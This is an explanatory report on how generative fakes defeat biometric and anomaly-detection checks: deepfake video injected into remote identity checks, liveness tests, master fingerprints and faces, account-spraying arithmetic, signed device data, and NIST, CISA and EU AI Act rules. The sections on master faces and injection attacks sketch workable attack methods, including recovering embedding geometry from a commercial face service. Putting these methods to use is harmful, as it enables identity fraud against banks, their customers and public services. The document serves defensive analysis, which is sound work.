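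Even in the worst case, a failed voice check is useful evidence of fraud. The verifier would reject 40% of the clones but only 3% of genuine callers, so a rejection would still multiply the odds of fraud by about 13. A bank can therefore investigate callers who fail the check without treating a pass as permission to move money. The tax office already uses voices partly in this way. It creates voiceprints in some cases of suspected unauthorised access to tax records, presumably to recognise a fraudster who calls again.

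## Face and fingerprint verification

A bank controls neither the microphone a caller uses nor the camera in a remote face check. At a guarded door, the site owns the camera, and a guard may notice someone in a silicone mask. A phone that unlocks by face or fingerprint relies on its own sensor, so a thief needs the phone and usually a physical fake of the owner's face or fingerprint.

In a remote check, a person applying from home for a bank account or a benefit sends pictures of an identity document and a video of their face. Software compares the face in the video with the one on the document. If the applicant is a fraudster, the video comes from their own device.

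### Liveness tests for masks and screens

A face recogniser may accept a good photograph of the right person, so many systems add a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera. A passive test looks for signs of a fake in ordinary footage, such as the edge of a mask. An active test asks the user to do something, such as smile or turn their head. An active test is also a freshness test if the user can't predict the instruction.

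The US Department of Homeland Security tested both kinds against presentation attacks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The table, based on Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, shows how many products met the department's minimum requirements.

| Requirement | Active tests (6 products) | Passive tests (12 products) |
|---|---|---|
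| Rejects few genuine users | 2 | 8 |
| Accepts few fakes | 3 | 1 |

Most of the passive products were easy for genuine users to pass but accepted too many fakes. The exception, a Paravision product, accepted 1.7% of fakes, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active product from Idemia accepted 3.3% of fakes, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active product rejected every fake but also about 6% of genuine users.

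The companies chose to enter, so the average product on the market may be worse than those tested. The results are also weak evidence of how well the products resist injection, because the testers presented their fakes to a real camera.

### Why injected video passes

A remote check accepts an applicant if the face matches the document and the liveness test detects a living person. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains how a real-time deepfake meets both conditions. The attacker has a document with the victim's photograph. A generative model puts the victim's face over the attacker's in each frame of a live video, and the attacker injects the altered video into the check. The face matches because the model copied it from the document. The liveness test detects natural movement because the attacker is really moving, and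 there is no mask or screen for it to detect.

Commercial liveness checks have been vulnerable for years. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li and colleagues used a single photograph to animate a face that could get past representative commercial systems, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). Wang, Luo and Lau found in 2024 that injected video also defeated liveness checks in mobile apps, even where the supplier advertised an active test, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026).

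A system can also run a deepfake detector on the video. But like the countermeasures for cloned voices, these detectors learn the faults of the generators in their training data. Firc and colleagues say that detectors do worse on unfamiliar material, citing tests across datasets and a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated in 2024.

### Turning the head during a face swap

A challenge such as "turn your head to the left" stops a recording, but a real-time face swap can pass if the system checks only for the movement, because the fake face copies the attacker's movements. The challenge can still help if the movement makes the generator produce visible errors, for example at the edge of the face or where a hand covers it.

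Firc and colleagues measured how much asking people to perform actions on camera helps to detect face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which a face-swap program replaced their face with someone else's. One program used a model trained in advance for each impersonated person, and the other worked from four photographs. Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine actions in random order. A deepfake detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the video.

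The detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores over all the actions. Some of this gain may come from the extra footage, because the still part was short.

The next table gives the AUC for each type of action.

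| Action | Program with a trained model | Program using photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The second program was harder to detect when part of the face was covered than when the person held still. That program had a function that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face unaltered, which probably prevented the errors the challenge was meant to provoke. The researchers did not repeat the test with the function switched off, so this is unconfirmed. With only six volunteers, most of the other differences could be due to chance.

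The complete system, which also required people to finish each action in time, accepted two of the 72 attacks. It also rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, which is too many for a bank with thousands of applicants. Attackers took a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds to complete an action, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Part of that delay came from generating and transmitting the video, so faster hardware would probably reduce it.

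Asking users to turn their heads still has some value in 2026, as long as a detector examines the video during the turn. But a service that chose its challenges a few years ago may be asking for an action that newer generative models can fake well.

### Checking where the video came from

Another approach is to look for the injection itself. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes detecting the software that imitates a camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* uses the phone's motion sensors to record how the phone moves while the user takes a selfie. If the video shakes while the phone lies still, it probably didn't come from the phone's camera.

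An attacker who controls the phone might also forge the motion data, but would then have to make it match the video, much as an intruder in a water plant has to keep the readings from different sensors consistent. The researchers tested only stand-ins for real attacks, such as stationary phones and time-shifted motion data, and present the work as an initial benchmark.

### What the injection standards measure

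ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, covers only presentation attacks. The European standards body CEN therefore published CEN/TS 18099 in 2024 for injection attacks. It distinguishes the injection method, which is how the data get into the system, from the injection instrument, which is the fake itself. A laboratory might use a virtual camera as the method and a face swap as the instrument. The laboratory measures whether the system detects such attacks and still accepts legitimate users.

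Since the 2026 edition covers only injection attacks, a product can pass and still accept someone wearing a mask. The edition also excludes evaluating cryptographic components, and it doesn't count fakes that a system rejects only for their poor quality. The last rule makes sense because a weak product could otherwise score well by rejecting blurred deepfakes.

A European specification for identity checks by trust services, such as companies that issue digital certificates, now requires independent testing under CEN/TS 18099, according to the *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* paper. ISO/IEC is developing an international standard, 25456, from CEN/TS 18099. Experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods for the new standard, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Such a list would make results from different laboratories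 easier to compare. The results would still give little indication of how a product would perform against next year's generators, so a buyer would also need to know when the laboratory ran the test and what fakes it used.

### One fingerprint that matches many people

The attacks on faces and voices described above need at least a photograph or recording of the victim. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) generated fingerprints that can match people the attacker knows nothing about. In the authentication game, this is an attack with m = 0.

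The attack exploits the small fingerprint sensors on phones, which capture only part of a finger. Users can't place a finger in exactly the same position each time, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. Partial prints from different fingers are also more alike than full prints, and some patterns are much more common than others.

Bontrager and colleagues trained a GAN on real fingerprints. The generator turns a list of 100 numbers into a fingerprint image. A search program tried different lists, counted how many people each image matched, and used the best lists to choose new ones. The researchers tested the prints that matched the most people on 360 other people, with 12 partial prints stored for each.

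The table shows the share of people whom a single print matched. Each result in the second column comes from a print designed for that setting and matching program. The last two columns show how well a print designed for the first program at the strictest setting worked against two other programs.

| False match rate setting | Program used in the search | Second commercial program | Older open-source program |
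|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.11% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.50% | 3.61% | 2.78% |
| 1 in 100 | 76.67% | 25.28% | 31.39% |

At the strictest setting, where a stranger's print has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching on each try, the generated print matched 1.11% of people. That is only four people out of 360, so the true rate could be quite different. A stranger's print also gets twelve tries, so on average it would match at most 0.12% of people, and the generated print's rate was about nine times that. At the 1 in 1,000 setting, a stranger's print would match at most 1.2% of people on average, compared with 22.5% for the generated print.

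Some of the attack's success against the other programs also came from the twelve stored prints. Bontrager and colleagues write that their prints did around 30 times better than an average fingerprint against the open-source program at the two looser settings. The researchers seem to have compared the share of people their prints matched with an average fingerprint's match rate in a single comparison. If an average fingerprint also gets twelve chances, the advantage could be less than threefold.

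The researchers tested only images, so a real attacker would still have to make an artificial finger that passes the sensor and any liveness test. A larger sensor at a plant door would capture more of the finger, which should make the attack harder. *PrintListener* (2024) extends the idea by using the sound of a finger's friction and preparing separate master prints for different fingerprint patterns, such as left loops. That gives the attacker some information about the target, so m is no longer quite zero.

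### How accounts and attempts set the risk

Suppose a fake matches 1% of enrolled users, about the share in the strictest test. If an attacker has one particular phone, the chance of unlocking it with this fake is 1%. If the attacker can try the fake once on each of N accounts and doesn't care which one opens, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the share of users the fake matches. The table compares this with an ordinary stranger at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and with an attacker who has five fakes that each match a different 1% of users.

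| Accounts (N) | Stranger, one try each | One fake, one try each | Five fakes, five tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 5% | 99% | above 99.9% |

A limit on attempts protects the owner of a single phone well. Repeating the same fake adds little, so an attacker with five attempts needs five different fakes. But the limit does little for a service with many accounts if the attacker tries each account only once. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (Durbet and Lafourcade, 2024) compares this to password spraying, in which an attacker makes a few guesses at each of many accounts. To notice the attack, the service would have to count failures across all its accounts. The attack is far more practical against a server than against fingerprint locks on phones, because trying a hundred locks would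 mean getting hold of a hundred phones.

A door camera can have the same problem if it compares each visitor with all 500 enrolled employees. A single attempt then amounts to 500 comparisons, and the fake has a 99% chance of opening the door. If the visitor must first present a badge, the system compares the face with only one stored face, and the chance falls to 1%.

The formula also gives the largest number of people a system can enrol for a chosen level of risk. To keep the chance of a false match below 1% when a stranger makes one attempt, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 can enrol about 100 people. Durbet and Lafourcade conclude that current biometric systems aren't accurate enough to resist untargeted attacks, even with small databases. They assume the worst case, including unlimited attempts, so a system with strict limits on attempts will do better than their conclusion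 suggests.

### Master faces

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) reported that one generated face could in some cases match more than 20% of the people in a standard collection of photographs. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) found that such faces mostly remained effective in simulated presentation attacks.

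A year later, *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the published faces on six newer recognisers. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the earlier work had reported that the faces matched 17% to 22% of people not used in the search. Terhörst and colleagues found matches with between 0.01% and 0.31%, about the rate for ordinary strangers. One of the six recognisers was ArcFace, which had done badly against imitations of a known person in the authentication game. An attacker with no data on the target has much less to exploit in a recogniser that separates people well, even if a photograph easily deceives it.

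*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) revived the attack by designing faces for a particular recogniser. Many organisations use a commercial face-comparison service, and some disclose which one. An attacker can sign up for the same service and submit their own collection of faces.

Like voice verifiers, these recognisers compare vectors by their cosine. If A is the hidden matrix with the faces' vectors, each of length 1, as its columns, the cosines for all pairs form the matrix

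S = AᵀA.

The attacker can estimate S from the service's scores and then calculate a matrix L for which LᵀL = S. The columns of L may point in different directions from the hidden vectors, but they have the same angles between them, and only the angles determine which faces match. The attacker can therefore map where faces cluster, choose a few points close to as many faces as possible, and generate a face for each point.

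The next table shows the share of people in two test collections who matched at least one of the attacker's faces. The results are for Amazon's Rekognition service at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Faces tried per person | Random faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% to 0.06% | 0.14% to 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.10% to 0.11% | 0.20% to 0.33% |
| 30 | 0.29% to 0.33% | 0.82% to 1.04% |

The queries cost about $100. The study's master faces had their largest advantage over random faces on an open-source recogniser at a stricter setting, where they matched 0.076% of people, 9.5 times the 0.008% that random faces matched.

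For a single account, these chances are still small. If an attacker made ten tries on each of a service's 1,000 accounts, random faces would have about a two in three chance of opening at least one, and master faces would raise that chance to between 86% and 96%. Master faces therefore make large databases somewhat more vulnerable, but most of the risk exists without them. Paik and Hwang tested only the matching step, not a working deployment, where a liveness test and monitoring for thousands of failed logins would both make the attack harder.

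### Frauds that passed a face check

In the known frauds, attackers had pictures of the people they impersonated. In 2025, a man in Amsterdam used stolen identity documents and deepfake selfies to open at least 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO. Some of the documents came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat (Dutch News, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). The bank started investigating after one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man. In June 2026, a court sentenced the fraudster to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank over €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026).

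A fraudster with many stolen documents can also choose a victim they resemble, so a face swap has less to change. In the US government's tests of face matching, the median product's false match rate was about 11 times higher for people of similar demographics than for random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

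Banks in Vietnam must scan the sender's face for transfers of 10 million dong or more. A money-laundering group paid or persuaded local people to open accounts and submit a 30-second video, then used AI versions of their faces to approve transfers without them, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder 39m*. Stricter matching would not have helped, because the faces belonged to the real account holders.

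In 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to obtain digital certificates in the names of 30 people. Such certificates allow the holder to sign documents with legal force. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), the suspect appeared on live video with a generated face and used a lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine identity documents. The face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. SC Media does not report how many attempts succeeded, so this case is weaker evidence of a failed check than the Dutch and Vietnamese cases are.

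The forged documents may have been as important as the face, and a better liveness test would not detect them. In the US tests, only one of seven products for checking identity documents met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

All three cases involved remote checks for financial or administrative services, not entry to a power station, water plant or other critical site. An intruder at a guarded gate would need a physical disguise and would risk arrest on the spot, whereas the suspect in Spain could fail and try again from another of the more than 320 phone lines that police found.

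## Signed data, device keys and official rules

Anyone who observes a face, a voice or a stream of plant readings learns something about how to imitate it. But a device can prove that it holds a secret key without revealing the key. If a device signs its data, a generated imitation sent over the network fails the signature check, however realistic it is. A signature only proves which key signed the data, so the data can still be false, and many devices have no key.

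### How a signature stops replay and generation

Suppose a flow meter holds a secret key and the control room holds the matching public key. For each reading y, the meter raises a counter c by one and sends y, c and the signature

σ = Sign(secret key, y, c).

The control room uses the public key to check that σ is a valid signature for these values. It accepts the reading only if c is higher than the last accepted count, so it rejects replayed messages. If an attacker changes the count or the reading, the signature check fails. A generative model that produces a convincing value for y still can't produce σ without the private key.

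In the authentication game, replay succeeds once m reaches n because old observations are as good as new ones. The counter removes that condition. The game also puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, whereas a signature is secure only if that power is limited. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* set a minimum key strength of 112 bits, which means an attack should take about 2¹¹² steps, or more than 100 trillion years at a trillion steps a second. Recording more signed readings gives the attacker practically no help unless someone finds a much faster attack on the algorithm or extracts the key from the device.

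A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. An intruder on the line could delay signed readings so that operators saw the plant as it was ten minutes earlier. A signed time stamp or a fresh challenge would expose the delay. The challenge is an unpredictable number that the control room sends and the meter signs together with its reading. For logins, NIST requires a challenge of at least 64 bits. At that length, an attacker who had recorded the answers to a million challenges would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance that the next random challenge was one of them. The challenge doesn't have to stay secret, unlike a watermark in a plant's commands.

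People can log in the same way with a passkey, a key that their phone or computer creates for one website. The WebAuthn standard ties the key to the site's domain name, so a signature obtained by a fake bank site won't work at the real bank. One-time codes also come from a secret key, combined with a counter or a clock, but a fraudster can talk a victim into reading one out, perhaps with the help of a cloned voice.

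The owner often unlocks a passkey with a face or fingerprint. A learned check is therefore still part of the login, but an attacker with a deepfake also needs the owner's device or a copy of the key.

### False data with a valid signature

If the infected controller at Natanz had signed its reports, it would also have signed the old readings that Stuxnet replayed, with new message counts and the correct time. Giving each sensor its own key would have moved the problem to the sensors, because a pressure sensor puts a valid signature on the wrong pressure if an intruder has changed its calibration, and a thermometer does the same with a false temperature if someone warms it.

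Signatures still reduce what an intruder can forge. Signing keys in the controllers would stop the attacker whom Erba and colleagues placed between the controllers and the supervisory system. An attacker who had taken over one controller could forge only that controller's channels. In the tests on water systems, this limit made the learned attack less effective but hardly hindered the adaptive attacker on WADI.

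An eavesdropper can still read signed data, and can keep collecting it as training data for an attack through a compromised controller, unless the devices also encrypt their readings.

A camera that signed its video would make injection much harder and push fraudsters back to masks and screens, which liveness tests are designed to catch. It would not help against willing accomplices. In the Vietnamese laundering case, the account holders had cooperated with the gang and could have given it their phones as well as their facial data.

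### Lost keys and new customers

When a customer loses the phone that holds the key, the bank has to recognise them another way. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give several options for accounts at NIST's middle level of login security. The customer can present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or one code and another authenticator already linked to the account. Alternatively, the service can repeat the identity check. If it kept a good enough biometric sample or copy of the documents, it may repeat only the part that compares the person with that record.

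An attacker who can't forge a signature can report the phone lost and try to pass a face check instead. If a deepfake passes that check one time in twenty, a longer key doesn't reduce this risk. NIST requires the service to notify the owner of every recovery, which helps only if the owner reacts before the money is gone.

Account recovery requires a biometric comparison if the account has the highest login security and its owner first proved their identity in person under supervision. That supervision makes the stored sample trustworthy, but the recovery decision again depends on a learned check.

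New customers have not yet registered a key with the bank, so passkeys could not have stopped the Amsterdam fraudster, who opened new accounts. A signed chip in an identity document can expose a forgery, but a stolen document carries a valid signature, so the bank must still decide whether the applicant is the document's owner.

### Old equipment and slow adoption

The main industrial protocols have secure options. DNP3 Secure Authentication adds challenges and keyed responses to a protocol that electricity and water companies use to communicate with remote equipment. It focuses on protecting commands, and operators can leave ordinary readings unchallenged. IEC 62351 is a family of standards that adds authentication and encryption to several power-grid protocols. OPC UA, a newer protocol, has authentication and encryption built in, but operators can switch them off. Counting the products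 that support these standards would therefore overstate how many plants use them to protect readings.

Reliable figures on use seem to be lacking for all three. According to MeriTalk, CISA wrote in February 2026 that many operators still use insecure protocols. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) explains that CISA based its guidance on interviews with owners and operators. Interviews can show why companies hesitate, but they are a poor way to measure how many companies hesitate.

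Fear of outages is a major obstacle to adoption, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. An expired certificate, for example, could cut the control room off from a working pump. Official buying advice on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends products that give a loud warning when a certificate fails but don't let the failure stop critical processes. This is sensible for safety, but until someone renews the certificate, the plant may be relying on unauthenticated data again, and a learned detector may be the only check on that data.

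Operators can also keep their old devices and put a gateway in front of them to authenticate the traffic. This costs less than replacing the devices, but Help Net Security notes that it protects only what the gateway covers. An intruder between an old sensor and its gateway can feed in false readings, which the gateway will sign.

Passkeys face fewer obstacles, because people replace their phones every few years, while a plant may keep a controller for decades. Many passkeys can also be copied to a person's other devices through a cloud service, so someone who loses a phone may still have the key. NIST does not allow copyable keys at its highest level of login security. Even a precise count of passkeys would be a poor measure of account security, since a service that offers them may still accept a caller's voice as proof of identity.

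### NIST's rules for biometrics and injected media

NIST limits the use of biometrics at login partly because they "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass. NIST bans voice comparison, requires a physical device alongside other biometrics, and makes services offer an alternative without biometrics. It recommends comparing faces and fingerprints on the user's device, because a central system exposes many accounts to the same attack. A service that compares them centrally must authenticate the sensor or the device first.

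The companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers identity checks for new applicants and describes every type of remote check as vulnerable in some way to injected or forged media. Services must look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered phone, and analyse all submitted images and video for manipulation. They must test their automated image analysis on both genuine media and available forgeries. They must also record the kinds of forgery used and the share the software missed, and disclose this on request to the organisations that rely on them.

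NIST requires testing against generated data but sets no maximum for the share of forged media that the analysis may miss. The forgeries "available" for testing may also be older than the ones a fraudster uses. For checks with a live agent, NIST requires random requests, such as moving an object in front of the face. Firc and colleagues found that one face-swap program was harder to detect when something covered part of the face, so that request may already be a poor choice. The limit for document checks is also loose, allowing them to miss up to one forged document in ten.

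NIST writes these rules for US federal agencies and the services they use, so a private bank can keep authenticating callers by voice. Certification may extend the rules to other organizations. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new version that include detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

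### Advice for industrial plants

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that covers learned models in plants, including anomaly detectors. It advises operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to have testers attack their AI systems regularly, but it does not specify a test with generated readings.

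Some of CISA's advice would still help against generative attacks. It suggests training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. An intruder on the network can't change what an engineer hears next to a pump. CISA also warns that collecting operational data in one place to train a model gives attackers a valuable target, and that the trained model may retain traces of the data. An attacker who stole a supplier's copy of the plant's archive would have an enormous sample to use in a generative attack.

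The recommended fallback is for operators to return to conventional automation when a model's output falls below set performance or safety thresholds. This is less useful against forgery because a successful forgery doesn't trigger the detector, so the detector's performance appears normal.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, could make some testing compulsory. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must make high-risk systems resilient to manipulation, including, where appropriate, by inputs designed to make the model err. Such inputs would seem to include generated readings.

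Whether a plant's anomaly detector is a safety component depends on its purpose. The recitals of the 2024 Act, which guide its interpretation, give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, but exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then narrowed the definition. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is meant only to improve performance or convenience. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* adds a proviso about the consequences if such a feature fails, so the supplier's label may not always determine whether a system is a safety component.

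The same autoencoder could thus be high-risk if a company sells it to prevent tank overflows, but exempt if the company sells it only to catch intruders. The exempt version is more likely to face a deliberate forgery.

The 2024 Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as a bank's voice check or the face match in a remote application.

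Many of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. For uses listed in the Act itself, including critical infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. For safety components built into products under EU product-safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards may determine whether a system must be tested with generated readings to count as "resilient". A supplier can also meet the cybersecurity duty through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to the extent that its declaration under that law covers the same requirements.

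### Checks that nobody has to test

The table compares the duties in these texts for each kind of learned check.

| Learned check | Duty to test against generated data |
|---|---|
| Face and document images in remote identity checks | Yes, for services that must follow NIST's rules |
| Face or fingerprint at login | No specific duty; NIST recommends a target for fakes shown to the sensor |
| Voice at login | None; NIST bans the method for those it binds |
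| Anomaly detectors in plants and grids | None in the US guidance; a general duty of resilience in the EU from December 2027, if the detector is a safety component |
| Radio fingerprints | None |

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attacks and defences but doesn't require tests. Sector rules can add duties, as the European specification for trust services does for injected video. NIST responded to cloned voices with a ban, but it doesn't apply to voice lines at private banks.

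CISA already advises plant operators to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose how their AI features work. Without waiting for a rule, an operator could use the same contract to make the supplier report the detector's recall against replayed and generated readings, along with the write access the attacker was assumed to have.
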